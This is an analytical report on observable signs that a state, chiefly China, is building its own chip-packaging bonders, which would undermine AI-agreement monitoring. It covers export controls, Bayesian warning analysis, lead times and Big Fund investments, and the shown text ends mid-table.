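# Observable signs of a state program to build its own chip-packaging equipment

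## Packaging machines and why monitors would watch their makers

Chip packaging is the stage of chipmaking in which a factory stacks and joins finished pieces of silicon, called dies, to make a usable device. For an AI processor, this means putting a lot of memory very close to the part that calculates. Only a few firms, most of them in South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Singapore, make machines precise enough to do it. Under an international agreement to limit AI, inspectors who knew how many machines each firm had sold, and to whom, could estimate the largest number of AI chips that a country could assemble.

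The estimate fails if the country builds its own machines. A state that has lost access to the foreign makers, or fears that it will, has a reason to try. Such a program leaves traces: state funding, patents, job adverts, imported parts, trade-fair stands, deliveries to factories and eventually the chips themselves. Most of what outsiders know about these traces comes from China since 2023. The practical question is whether the traces appear before the machines are in use.

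### From memory die to AI chip

AI processors often sit idle while they wait for data. The industry's remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor so that far more data can flow at once (Zakaria, 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk).

A stack begins as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker etches narrow holes through each die and fills them with metal. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, are three to five micrometres wide and carry signals between the dies. A base die at the bottom routes signals in and out of the stack. Early stacks held four memory dies, and recent ones hold up to sixteen. A packaging plant then sets the finished stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

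Bonding machines are therefore used twice, first when the memory maker builds the stack and again when the packaging plant joins the stack and processor. Other machines matter too, including those for thinning wafers, moulding and testing, but every die in the finished device has to go through some kind of bonding, so bonders are a natural thing to count.

A thermocompression bonder picks up a die, uses cameras to line it up with the die below, and presses it down with a heated head until small metal bumps on the two surfaces join. The machine has to place the die to within a few micrometres, keep it flat, and heat and cool it quickly, thousands of times a day. A hybrid bonder uses no bumps. It brings two extremely flat and clean surfaces into contact so that insulator sticks to insulator, and later heating makes the copper pads expand and fuse. This allows much smaller and closer connections,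 but a speck of dust can ruin the joint and the alignment has to be many times finer. Both machines depend on good subcomponents, such as precision stages, heaters, cameras and position encoders. A country may be able to design a bonder well before it can make all of these.

Counting thermocompression bonders alone could miss something, because HBM makers use different bonding processes. Samsung and Micron press their memory dies together one at a time, with a film between them. SK Hynix, the third big HBM maker, heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, a method known as mass reflow. Zakaria reports that CXMT, China's leading memory company, is adopting mass reflow for its HBM3 generation. Mass reflow still requires precise machines to put each thin die in the right place, and SK Hynix later added a temporary bonding step to deal with warping. A monitor (anyone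 outside the state who tries to establish what it is building) therefore needs to know which process a factory runs to interpret a count of its machines.

### Few sellers, and a ceiling on output

Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea is the leading maker of thermocompression bonders for HBM. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) gives Hanmi's share of the world market as 71.2%, a figure from the research firm TechInsights. Its Korean rivals include SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary, and Hanwha Semitech. ASMPT in Singapore, the American-Singaporean firm Kulicke & Soffa, and Shinkawa and Toray Engineering in Japan also make thermocompression bonders. BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi) of the Netherlands is the best-known supplier for hybrid bonding, and EV Group of Austria makes machines that join entire wafers.

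The case for watching such firms comes from a wider argument about AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They consider it feasible to track newly made chips today because so few companies handle the key steps: three produce HBM, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging of frontier AI processors. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment as well would strengthen the controls on factories. They do not discuss bonder makers, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a dozen firms supply every bonder capable of packaging AI chips, monitors could use their order books to identify every place where those chips could be packaged.

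The list gives a ceiling, which in simple form is:

processors per year ≤ (machines × joins per hour × hours per year × yield) ÷ joins per processor

As an illustration with round numbers, a bonder that makes 300 joins an hour and runs for 7,000 hours a year makes 2.1 million joins. A processor with six stacks of eight memory dies needs 48 joins for its memory, so one machine could serve at most about 44,000 processors a year, or 22,000 if the yield (the share of products that meet specification) is 50%. On these figures, a few dozen uncounted machines would be a serious matter, and they would fit in a fairly ordinary industrial building.

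The ceiling is accurate only if the count of machines is. Monitors would have to include machines sold years ago, follow resales, and decide how to treat bonders that were sold for making phones or cameras but that an owner could convert. These are tedious bookkeeping problems, but the foreign makers' records would help with all of them.

Domestic machines are worse, because they add an unknown number to the first term of the formula. Foreign makers' sales still show how much a country could package on foreign machines, but they no longer show the most it could package in total. A state would acquire unmonitored packaging capacity this way, which is the ability to package a militarily or politically significant number of AI chips on machines that monitors have not counted. Even excellent bonders are of little use without advanced memory and processor dies, so monitors would want to count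 dies too. But if the state has the dies and the agreement relies on the bonder count, that count would not reveal the breach.

### What it takes to build a bonder

Toolmaking is slow, partly because a machine that works on its maker's bench may fail on a customer's production line. Customers therefore put a new machine through qualification, a trial on their own line, before placing repeat orders. The table lists the usual order of events and the sign each tends to leave. A sign is an observation that is more likely if a toolmaking program exists than if it does not.

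| Step | What happens | Signs it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A state fund, local government or parent company puts money into a toolmaker | Shareholder registers, fund announcements, company filings |
| Design | Engineers work out the motion, heating and alignment systems | Patents, job adverts |
| Parts | The firm buys stages, cameras, encoders and heaters, often from abroad | Customs records, suppliers' sales |
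| Prototype | The firm builds and tests a first machine | Trade-fair exhibits, product announcements |
| Qualification | A chipmaker tries the machine on its own line | Reports of a delivery, remarks to investors |
| Repeat orders | The chipmaker buys more of the same model | Revenue and order figures, factory expansion |
| Volume use | The machines package products for sale | Finished memory stacks and AI chips that outsiders can buy and take apart |

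Real programs can skip, reorder or repeat the steps in the table. A company that already makes bonders for simpler chips can skip much of the early work, and its first parts order may look like routine business. State money can arrive late, after a private firm has shown that its prototype works. If a machine fails qualification, engineers go back to redesign a heater or find a better stage. An outsider could easily mistake the second round of patents and imports for a new program.

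A monitor's conclusions should change most when a machine goes from prototype to repeat orders. An exhibited machine shows that somebody can build one. Second and third orders from the same memory maker suggest that it works at a tolerable yield, and by then volume use may be close.

### Can China still buy the machines?

Zakaria wrote in November 2025 that export controls did not then restrict the sale of bonding equipment for HBM. That is mostly right, since the equipment lists did not cover it, but a sale could still be restricted because of who the buyer was.

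The American list is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. As of August 2026, its strictest categories for chipmaking tools covered etching, deposition, lithography and inspection, including certain machines that etch through-silicon vias, the holes in a memory die. They did not include bonders, the machines that join dies together. Die bonders with a placement accuracy finer than ten micrometres are in a lower category, which the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. That control does not by itself require a licence for China.

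Restrictions on particular buyers go further. In December 2024 the United States introduced controls on 24 more types of equipment and made 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of firms that face special licence requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Sixteen listed firms, nine of them new, received an extra restriction on goods made outside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a foreign-made bonder bound for one of those firms can need an American licence if it contains a chip made with American tools. The bureau tells exporters to treat any chip in the machine as a warning that it was made with such tools.

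The requirement depends on where the exporter is based. The rule largely exempts Dutch and Japanese sellers. For South Korean sellers, it covers only a higher category of tools, which excludes bonders. A company that is based in Singapore and ships from there has no such exemption. American sellers face the tightest restrictions, because a separate control covers goods for Chinese facilities that make "advanced-node" chips, and the 2024 rule changed that definition to include HBM. Even this control applies to individual buildings, so it might not cover a packaging hall separate from the memory factory.

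The rule also extended an existing control on helping Chinese firms build chipmaking equipment beyond "front-end" tools, those that process wafers before packaging. Some American parts for a Chinese-built bonder may now need a licence, depending on how the regulations classify the finished machine. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore have more trouble buying an American component than a Chinese memory maker has buying a complete Korean bonder.

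Little has changed since. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from June 2026, found no substantive American update to the equipment controls after December 2024. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 covered lithography, deposition and other wafer-processing tools, and both governments still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories. The best evidence on South Korea is commercial. Hanmi sponsored the SEMICON China trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026 and launched two bonders there that join processors and HBM on an interposer. It would have had little reason to do that if it could not sell in China. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments have left bonders out of every amendment since 2023.

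A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, could quickly change this position by pressing allied governments to match American controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies its main targets as lithography and equipment suppliers such as ASML, Nikon and Canon. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) does not name bonders, but it could still cover them, because officials would have to restrict any chipmaking tool that no "country of concern" produces in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Whether the ban covers foreign bonders would then depend on how good Chinese ones are, which monitors find hard to establish.

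The second way is more certain. The bill would deny a set of "covered facilities" nearly all goods containing American technology, whatever the type of tool. These facilities include Chinese plants making advanced chips, anything owned by Huawei, and Chinese toolmakers; ChinaTalk also lists CXMT and the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt the same policy, with one possible 90-day extension, before the United States applied it to their exporters directly. The bill would come close to cutting off the buyers that matter most to HBM.

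The MATCH Act is not yet law. It was introduced in the House on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). By July, lawmakers had moved to put three China-focused export measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). At the end of November, five EU governments backed Dutch opposition to the act, according to Politico (cited in Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

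China's program since 2023 has therefore been preparation for a cut-off that has so far reached only some buyers and sellers. This affects how far its record applies to other states. A Chinese memory maker that can still order from Hanmi has less reason to put up with an unreliable domestic bonder, so qualification may take longer than it would under a full embargo. Chinese toolmakers also advertise, because they want to win customers from foreign rivals and impress investors. A state under embargo, or one bound by a treaty it meant to break, would probably move faster and publish less. A Chinese HBM stack on the market today is weak evidence of Chinese bonders, since a Korean machine may well have joined it.

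## When a sign counts as a warning

To judge a sign such as a Chinese memory stack, a monitor needs to know how often it appears in states with a toolmaking program and how often it appears in states without one.

Intelligence officers have written about warning for decades, but Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little consensus on how to define it. A workable definition for monitoring toolmaking is that a sign counts as a warning if it shows that a program is likely enough to justify a response and appears while that response can still work.

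### How much one sign should change the estimate

The likelihood ratio of a sign is the probability of seeing it if the state has a program, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state has none. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains the idea with troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not, the ratio is 2. Zlotnick was a CIA analyst who took part in trials of the method. The analysts judged only the ratios, and a computer did the multiplication:

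odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a monitor starts with a 10% probability that a state has a program, which is odds of 1 to 9. The monitor then sees a sign that appears in 80% of states with a program and 40% of those without. The ratio of these rates is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability rises to about 18%. A sign with rates of 95% and 5% has a ratio of 19, which would instead raise the odds to 19 to 9 and the probability to about 68%.

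Among 1,000 such states, 100 have a program and 900 do not. The weak sign appears in 80 of the 100 and 360 of the 900, so only about 18% of the states that show it have a program. The strong sign appears in 95 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, which raises that share to about 68%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the lower false-alarm rate. If the weak sign appeared in 95% of states with a program but still in 40% of the others, the share would reach only about 21%.

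Roberta Wohlstetter described the same difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called the clues that pointed to the Japanese attack "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory material around them "noise". She argued that American analysts had plenty of signals but could pick them out only after the attack. In chip packaging, most of the noise comes from ordinary business. Firms that make bonders for phone chips or cameras also apply for patents, hire motion-control engineers and rent stands at trade fairs.

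Cynthia Grabo, a longtime US warning analyst, worked with lists of "indicators", actions that an adversary might take before a war. American agencies began compiling these lists in about 1948. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) thought that analysts learned a lot by writing such a list, but that ticking off its items had never produced a warning. She cared more about how rarely an action had occurred in peacetime, including during crises that did not lead to war. A few nearly unique preparations could matter more than a long list of common ones.

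Monitors can sometimes measure how rare a sign is among innocent sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for hidden AI computing sites, which draw a lot of electricity day and night. Of 796 metered buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, six (0.8%) typically had an average load above 90% of their peak. A nationally representative model of American buildings gave a far lower figure, about 8 in 492,000. Among 492,000 buildings, inspectors would therefore have to visit about 3,700 innocent ones if the metered sample is typical, but about eight if the model is right. The likelihood ratios from the two sources differ by a factor of several hundred, even though an ordinary electricity meter can detect this sign. For most signs of toolmaking, monitors would have to guess the false-alarm rate, so they should be wary of very high likelihood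 ratios.

Not seeing a sign is also evidence, provided that the monitor would have noticed it. For example, a sign might appear in 95% of cases with a program and 5% of cases without one. If the monitor always notices this sign when it occurs, not seeing it lowers the probability of a program from 10% to about 0.6%. If the monitor would notice it only one time in ten, not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 9%. Grabo insisted that analysts distinguish true negatives from a lack of information, and disliked the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of finding any.

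### Several signs from one source

Suppose a toolmaker announces in a press release that it has built a bonder, that a state fund helped pay for it, and that a memory maker will try it out. A monitor could log these as three signs, give each a likelihood ratio of 2, and multiply them to get 8. That would raise the probability of a program from 10% to 47%.

The toolmaker's release should count as one sign, not three, because all three of its claims depend on the honesty of one company that wants to impress investors. If the company is exaggerating, all three may be wrong. If the release has a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability is 18%. News stories that repeat the release add nothing, since they would appear whether or not it was true. A statement from the memory maker or a customs record of the parts would add more, because either could contradict the toolmaker.

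The general rule is to judge each new sign in light of those already in hand, by comparing how likely it now is if there is a program with how likely it is if there is not. Zlotnick shows how sharply the result can change, using the case of a large country that threatens a small neighbour. By the time the troops move, earlier threats and alerts have ruled out the possibility that nothing is going on. The country is either invading or making a very serious bluff, and troop movements are about equally likely in both cases, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

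Something similar can happen with packaging. After a few signs, nobody doubts that the state is interested in bonders. The two remaining explanations are a program to package AI chips and a subsidised but ordinary business making machines for simpler chips. Another grant or patent fits both, so it should barely change the monitor's estimate.

Export bans need different treatment because a ban on selling bonders is a reason to start a program rather than evidence of one. Zlotnick warns that analysts easily misjudge such causes. President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba were more likely if missiles were on the way, but he hoped the warnings would keep them out. Zlotnick suggests imagining even odds before the news and estimating directly what the odds would be after it. Evidence also goes stale. A two-year-old report that a domestic bonder failed on a customer's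 line may have little bearing on the model the firm sells today.

Analysts have tested the method on past crises. Grabo reports that it gave odds of 3 to 1 in mid-November 1950 that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale, which it did later that month. For Cuba in 1962, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles being there in mid-September and about even by the first week of October, a week before the United States discovered them. These results are respectable, but the analysts who chose the ratios knew how each crisis had ended. Grabo doubted that the method would help much with timing or protect against deception. She valued it mainly because it made people examine each item of evidence properly.

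### Existence, progress and capacity

A monitor wants to know whether a program exists, how far it has progressed and how many chips it could package. A sign that settles one of these questions may be almost useless for another.

Calling a sign "strong evidence" means little without saying what it is evidence of. A bonder displayed at a trade fair, for example, is good evidence that somebody is trying to build bonders. It is much weaker evidence of progress, because the machine could be a mock-up, a first prototype or the latest unit of a model that a memory maker already runs. A monitor learns almost nothing about capacity from it. The exhibit might be 19 times as likely with a program as without one, yet equally likely whether the state owns two machines or two hundred, which would make its likelihood ratio for capacity 1.

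A monitor can be certain that a program exists and still know little about how much it can produce. In the earlier illustration, one bonder could serve at most about 44,000 processors a year. If the monitor can only narrow the number of machines to between 5 and 50, and the yield to between 30% and 80%, the output could be anything from 66,000 to 1.8 million processors a year.

Military analysts have met the same pattern. Grabo writes in *Strategic Warning* that they have a good chance of telling whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They are less reliable on whether the preparations are complete, even less reliable on when they will be complete, and least reliable on the date of the attack. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months. They correctly concluded that the Soviet army would attack and would be ready at any time after 1 August.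 The attack on the night of 8 August still caught the Japanese army in Manchuria without immediate warning.

In China, toolmakers advertise their bonders, so there is little doubt that an effort exists. New signs there are useful mostly for judging its progress and capacity. When a state hides its program, the hardest thing to establish may be whether the program exists.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long a monitor has between recognising a sign and the arrival of unmonitored packaging capacity:

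lead time = date of capacity − (date of the sign + delay before it becomes public + time to analyse it)

An imaginary program reaches significant capacity 48 months after it starts. Its engineers file a patent application in month 12, and the patent office publishes it in month 30, after about the usual delay. The firm exhibits a machine in month 36. After the first chips from the new line go on sale, a laboratory takes one apart to see how it was made and publishes this teardown in month 54. The last column of the table allows two months for analysis and twelve for a government to respond.

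| Sign | Month it becomes public | Lead time if analysis is instant | Months to spare after analysis and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application | 30 | 18 months | 4 |
| Trade-fair exhibit | 36 | 12 months | −2 |
| Product teardown | 54 | −6 months | −20 |

Only the patent gives a government enough time to respond. The government would have to check the finding, confront the other state, bring allies along and then take action that has an effect, which might take twelve months. The exhibit gives only about ten months' warning. The twelve-month figure is a guess, however, and if the government could respond in six months, the exhibit would leave four months to spare.

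The earliest signs tend to be the least conclusive. A patent may come from a university group that never builds anything, while a teardown can be close to proof. A monitor who waits for better evidence has less lead time. In this example, waiting from the patent to the exhibit takes six months, and the government had only four to spare.

The calculation is also easier in hindsight. In month 30, nobody outside the program knows that capacity will arrive in month 48. The monitor may only be able to estimate that it is one to three years away. A government that needs a year to respond must then either act at once or wait and risk responding too late.

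Planned dates also slip. In a study of 162 planned attacks that Grabo cites, about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. American agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range groups, but mostly stopped because the groupings misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been ready at the border since May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Toolmaking steps have a more natural order than military preparations, but a monitor should not treat them as a timetable either.

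Lead time also depends on how much capacity counts as significant. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Packaging has a similar problem. If a quarter of the planned output is enough to matter, and the program reaches that level in month 42, every lead time in the table is six months shorter.

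### Warnings that nobody acts on

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in famous intelligence failures, the leaders who received the information made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected it, who seldom made them. He also doubted that reform could do much about this. A more sensitive warning system misses less but raises more false alarms, and people stop listening after enough of them.

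Grabo recounts that in 1939 and 1940 Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for the attack in the west. Hitler is said to have postponed it 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, the Dutch did not even alert their forces. Each of his earlier reports had been accurate when he made it, but after so many postponements the Dutch no longer believed him.

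Warnings about toolmaking programs are also likely to lose their audience, because new machines so often run late. A monitor who announces three years in a row that domestic bonders are about to enter volume use may be right about the program each time and still be ignored by the fourth. Saying nothing until the evidence is overwhelming is no better. The intelligence essay *On Warning* adds that officials have not really been warned unless they heard the warning recently and with enough emphasis to remember it. A paragraph about bonders in a long report on chip policy would probably not meet that standard.

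Part of the answer is to agree in advance how probable a program must be to justify each response. Acting makes sense when the expected harm from ignoring a real program is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm. At a probability of 18%, a government should act if missing a program would do more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 68%, it should act even if missing a program would do only half as much harm. Low-risk responses, such as asking for an explanation or assigning more analysts, are therefore reasonable on weak evidence, but suspending an agreement would require much stronger evidence. Similarly, Grabo argues that even a remote possibility of nuclear attack may deserve a leader's attention because the consequences would be so bad.

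### Formal models of detection

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a state will break an agreement wherever it is least likely to get caught, so monitoring works about as well as its weakest part. If monitors would catch 90% of secret bonder purchases but only 30% of secret toolmaking, their chance of catching a careful cheater is about 30%. This assumes that both routes are practical for the state. Toolmaking is far slower and harder than buying, so some states would buy anyway, despite the higher risk of getting caught.

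Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between states that hide nuclear weapons programs and outsiders who look for them. They give concealment a score P, which starts at 20, and detection a score D, which starts at 50. The probability of catching a secret attempt is

0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The figure is 98% when detection leads by ten points, 55% when the scores are level, and 12% when detection trails by ten points. It therefore depends almost entirely on a narrow range of a scale that Allison and Herzog made up. They acknowledge this and offer the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

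Their assumption about how often states try is also shaky. They set the rate at 5% a year across all states and support it partly with a count of secret programs that came to light after 1991. That count omits any program that nobody found. A monitor who wants a starting probability for secret toolmaking, such as the 10% used above, would face the same problem.

In Allison and Herzog's model, the expected number of undetected attempts is proportional to one minus the minimum chance of detection. Raising that minimum from 10% to 15% would therefore reduce the number by only about 6%, although they write that it would halve the risk in their scenarios of explosive AI progress. Their finding about timing seems more useful for packaging. When concealment is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. They assume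 that commercial demand steadily improves the tools that help a state to hide, while monitoring improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. Bonders fit this description fairly well, since the ordinary chip business pays for better ones every year.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much detection would deter a country from cheating. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and one may secretly carry on. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating unnoticed is worth 3.2, and getting caught in time is worth 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the probability p of getting caught satisfies

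(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5

which gives p of about 32%. Deterrence may thus need much less than certain detection. But a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, so monitoring that is good enough to deter can be a poor source of warning. On Gan's figures, catching 90% of cheats within a year would take about six times as much monitoring, over three times the most that either country would pay for.

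In this model, slow responses shorten the time that the agreement remains workable. The time available to respond is the time the cheating country needs to catch up, minus the time the other country needs to restart its own program. It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. With an instant restart, the agreement remains workable until month 18.9. A one-month delay shortens that to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9.

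These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If undetected cheating were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the required probability of detection would be 50%. Gan also assumes that findings arrive at a steady average rate, but signs of toolmaking come in clusters, and the hypothetical program above produces none that outsiders can see for its first 30 months. Gan also treats every finding as true. With the stronger of the two signs in the earlier example, about one alarm in three would be false, and a government that restarted its AI program in response to a false alarm would have ended the agreement without cause.

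## State funds and company filings

Funding often comes first in a toolmaking program, and in China much of it is publicly recorded. The best-known source is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, a state-backed investor that buys stakes in chip companies. Its third phase, Big Fund III, registered as a company on 24 May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). That is slightly more than the first two phases combined. Reuters' *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024) gives 138.7 billion yuan for the first phase in 2014 and 204 billion yuan for the second in 2019.

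### How Big Fund III invests

The fund has 19 shareholders. The finance ministry owns 17.4% and China Development Bank Capital 10.5%. The six largest state banks disclosed their planned contributions, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, listed as 21.5 billion yuan from each of four banks, 20 billion from the Bank of Communications and 8 billion from the Postal Savings Bank. These add up to 114 billion yuan, a third of the fund's total. Reuters had reported the plan in September 2023, eight months before the fund was set up.

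Big Fund III buys shares in companies largely through sub-funds. Guotou Jixin, the sub-fund for equipment and materials, dates from December 2024. It has 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from Big Fund III, according to TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). Huaxin Dingxin covers advanced packaging and reusable chip designs. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*, citing company records, reported that a separate AI fund has 60.06 billion yuan from Big Fund III and a Shanghai state asset manager.

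State share purchases are easier to see than grants because China's company registry records who owns each company. Commercial databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha repackage the registry's data, and journalists watch them for changes, so an investment can become public without an announcement.

A 2026 deal that did not involve bonders shows how little such an entry may reveal. On 30 July the registry recorded Guotou Jixin as a new shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, and the Chinese financial news outlet 券商中国 reported it five days later in *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026). Shenyang Zhengxin's registered activities include selling superconducting materials and making pneumatic parts, but it is actually a holding company. Through other holding companies, it controls Compart, a Singapore-based maker of gas-flow parts for wafer-processing tools. Outsiders could trace this chain because a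 listed co-owner, Fortune Precision, had published details of the Compart purchase in 2025.

The company's registered capital was about 11 million yuan after the change, although investors had put in 2.17 billion yuan the year before. Chinese firms often book most of an investment elsewhere in their accounts, so registered capital can greatly understate how much money a firm has received, and the ownership percentages are more useful.

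Notices from listed companies give much more detail. A company on the Shanghai or Shenzhen exchange has to disclose large transactions, and smaller ones if they involve its directors or other connected parties. Most of what outsiders know about state money for Chinese bonders comes from these disclosures, which are required to protect small shareholders.

### From chip factories to tools

The Big Fund put very little of its early money into equipment. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that 60–70% of Phase I money in the early years went to chip manufacturing, and about 1% each to equipment and materials. One percent of Phase I's 138.7 billion yuan in capital would be about 1.4 billion yuan. Piotech, a toolmaker that later moved into bonding, was among the few equipment firms the fund supported.

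Phase II focused more on suppliers, but wafer factories still came first. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports that its largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC and that it also bought about 8.7% of the memory maker CXMT. The article, which draws on the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, describes Phase III as a clear break, with less money for mature wafer factories and more for packaging, tools, materials and AI chips. Guotou Jixin had been the busiest sub-fund. Its 71 billion yuan is about a fifth of Big Fund III's capital. That share is far above the earlier 1%, even though the money must also cover materials and much of it may be unspent.

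The break is less clean than the article suggests. In October 2026, two months after the article appeared, Huaxin Dingxin, the sub-fund that is supposed to handle packaging, took 15% of a company that the chipmaker Hua Hong had set up for a new wafer factory in Wuxi, according to registry data reported in 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元* (2026). The company's registered capital rose to $4.17 billion, so the stake would have cost about $625 million at face value, around nine times what Big Fund III had committed to its best-known bonding firm. An estimate of packaging investment based on the sub-funds' names would therefore include spending on a wafer factory.

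### The Piotech Jianke deal

Piotech (拓荆科技) mostly makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers. Its subsidiary Piotech Jianke, in Zhejiang province, makes bonders and related instruments. On 13 September 2025, Piotech published *关于向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的公告*, a notice about a plan to raise up to 1,039.5 million yuan for Jianke.

Guotou Jixin was to pay up to 450 million yuan for about 12.7% of Jianke and the right to nominate one of its three directors. Piotech would invest the same amount and keep 53.6%. The rest would come from employee shareholding vehicles (up to 100 million), a venture fund connected to Hua Hong (30 million) and an investment fund in Jianke's home town (9.5 million). TrendForce's industry sources said the investment was the first Big Fund III project to become public, nearly 16 months after the fund registered.

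The headline figure overstates the new money because about 271 million yuan of Piotech's share was an old loan to Jianke that it converted into equity. That leaves at most 769 million yuan in fresh cash. Separately, an existing shareholder planned to sell part of its stake, worth about 186 million yuan at the agreed price, to as many as six investors. Piotech did not name them in its notice and described them only as unconnected with itself and Jianke.

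The investors valued Jianke at 2.5 billion yuan before the new investment. An appraiser had reached about 2.53 billion by estimating Jianke's future earnings, but only 222 million by adding up what the firm owns. Jianke's book value at the end of 2024 was 55 million. The valuation therefore shows that the investors expected large sales, but the accounts do not show whether the machines worked well enough to earn them. Jianke had revenue of 97.3 million yuan in 2024 and none in the first quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2025, TrendForce reports revenue of 1.1 million and a loss of 37.5 million. One would expect such uneven revenue from a firm that sells a few expensive machines at irregular intervals, so a single half-year's figures could make a working toolmaker look like a failure.

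According to Piotech's notice, Jianke had launched hybrid bonders that join whole wafers, hybrid bonders that join dies to wafers, and fusion bonders, which join flat insulating surfaces without copper connections. It had also launched machines that prepare surfaces before bonding, measure alignment afterwards, and separate bonded wafers with a laser. Jianke had shipped products to customers in "advanced memory", logic chips and image sensors. The notice lists no thermocompression bonder and does not mention HBM. TrendForce, again following ijiwei, describes Jianke as a developer of hybrid bonders for HBM. Both descriptions could be right, since "advanced memory" might include HBM, but it might equally mean flash memory, whose makers also bond whole wafers.

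Outsiders learned all this partly by luck. One of Jianke's existing shareholders was an employee vehicle run by Piotech's general manager, which made the deal a related-party transaction, and it was large enough to require a shareholder vote. If Jianke had been an independent private firm, the only public trace might have been a new name in the registry. The notice came out before the parties signed the agreements, but the appraiser had finished its report in May, so the deal had already been in preparation for at least four months.

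Big Fund III's investment was a very late sign that somebody in China was building hybrid bonders. Jianke had been founded five years earlier, in September 2020, and was already shipping. Until then its main support had come from its parent, Piotech, where the state was already involved. The first-phase Big Fund was a Piotech shareholder, and 拓荆科技's *关于变更公司董事的公告* (2025), another notice of the same date, shows that the fund nominated two Piotech directors.

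### Money for other bonding firms

More deals followed, and in October 2026 several large toolmakers were buying into hybrid bonding. In *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, Hsiao (2026) reports that analysts think export controls have left China few ways to narrow the gap in chip performance, one of which is denser stacking.

The table's information on the Piotech deals comes from two company notices, 拓荆科技's *关于与关联方共同投资暨关联交易的公告* (2025) and *关于使用自有资金支付募投项目所需资金并以募集资金等额置换的公告* (2026). The source for the June share sale by Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a maker of etching machines, is 中信证券's *募集配套资金向特定对象发行股票发行过程和认购对象合规性的报告* (2026). TrendForce's *Chinese Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers Draw in New Investment* (2026) and 金融界's *中微公司全资子公司中微临港拟不超3500万元增资青禾晶元* (2026) cover the two funding rounds for iSABers, a private bonding firm. Yicai Global's *China's Naura to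 Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026) covers the purchase by Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers.

| Made public | Firm | Deal | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Xinfeng Precision, which makes thinning and dicing machines for 3D packaging | Piotech pays up to 270 million yuan for 16.4% | Existing shareholders |
| March 2026 | iSABers | About 500 million yuan, co-led by AMEC and Fortera Capital | iSABers |
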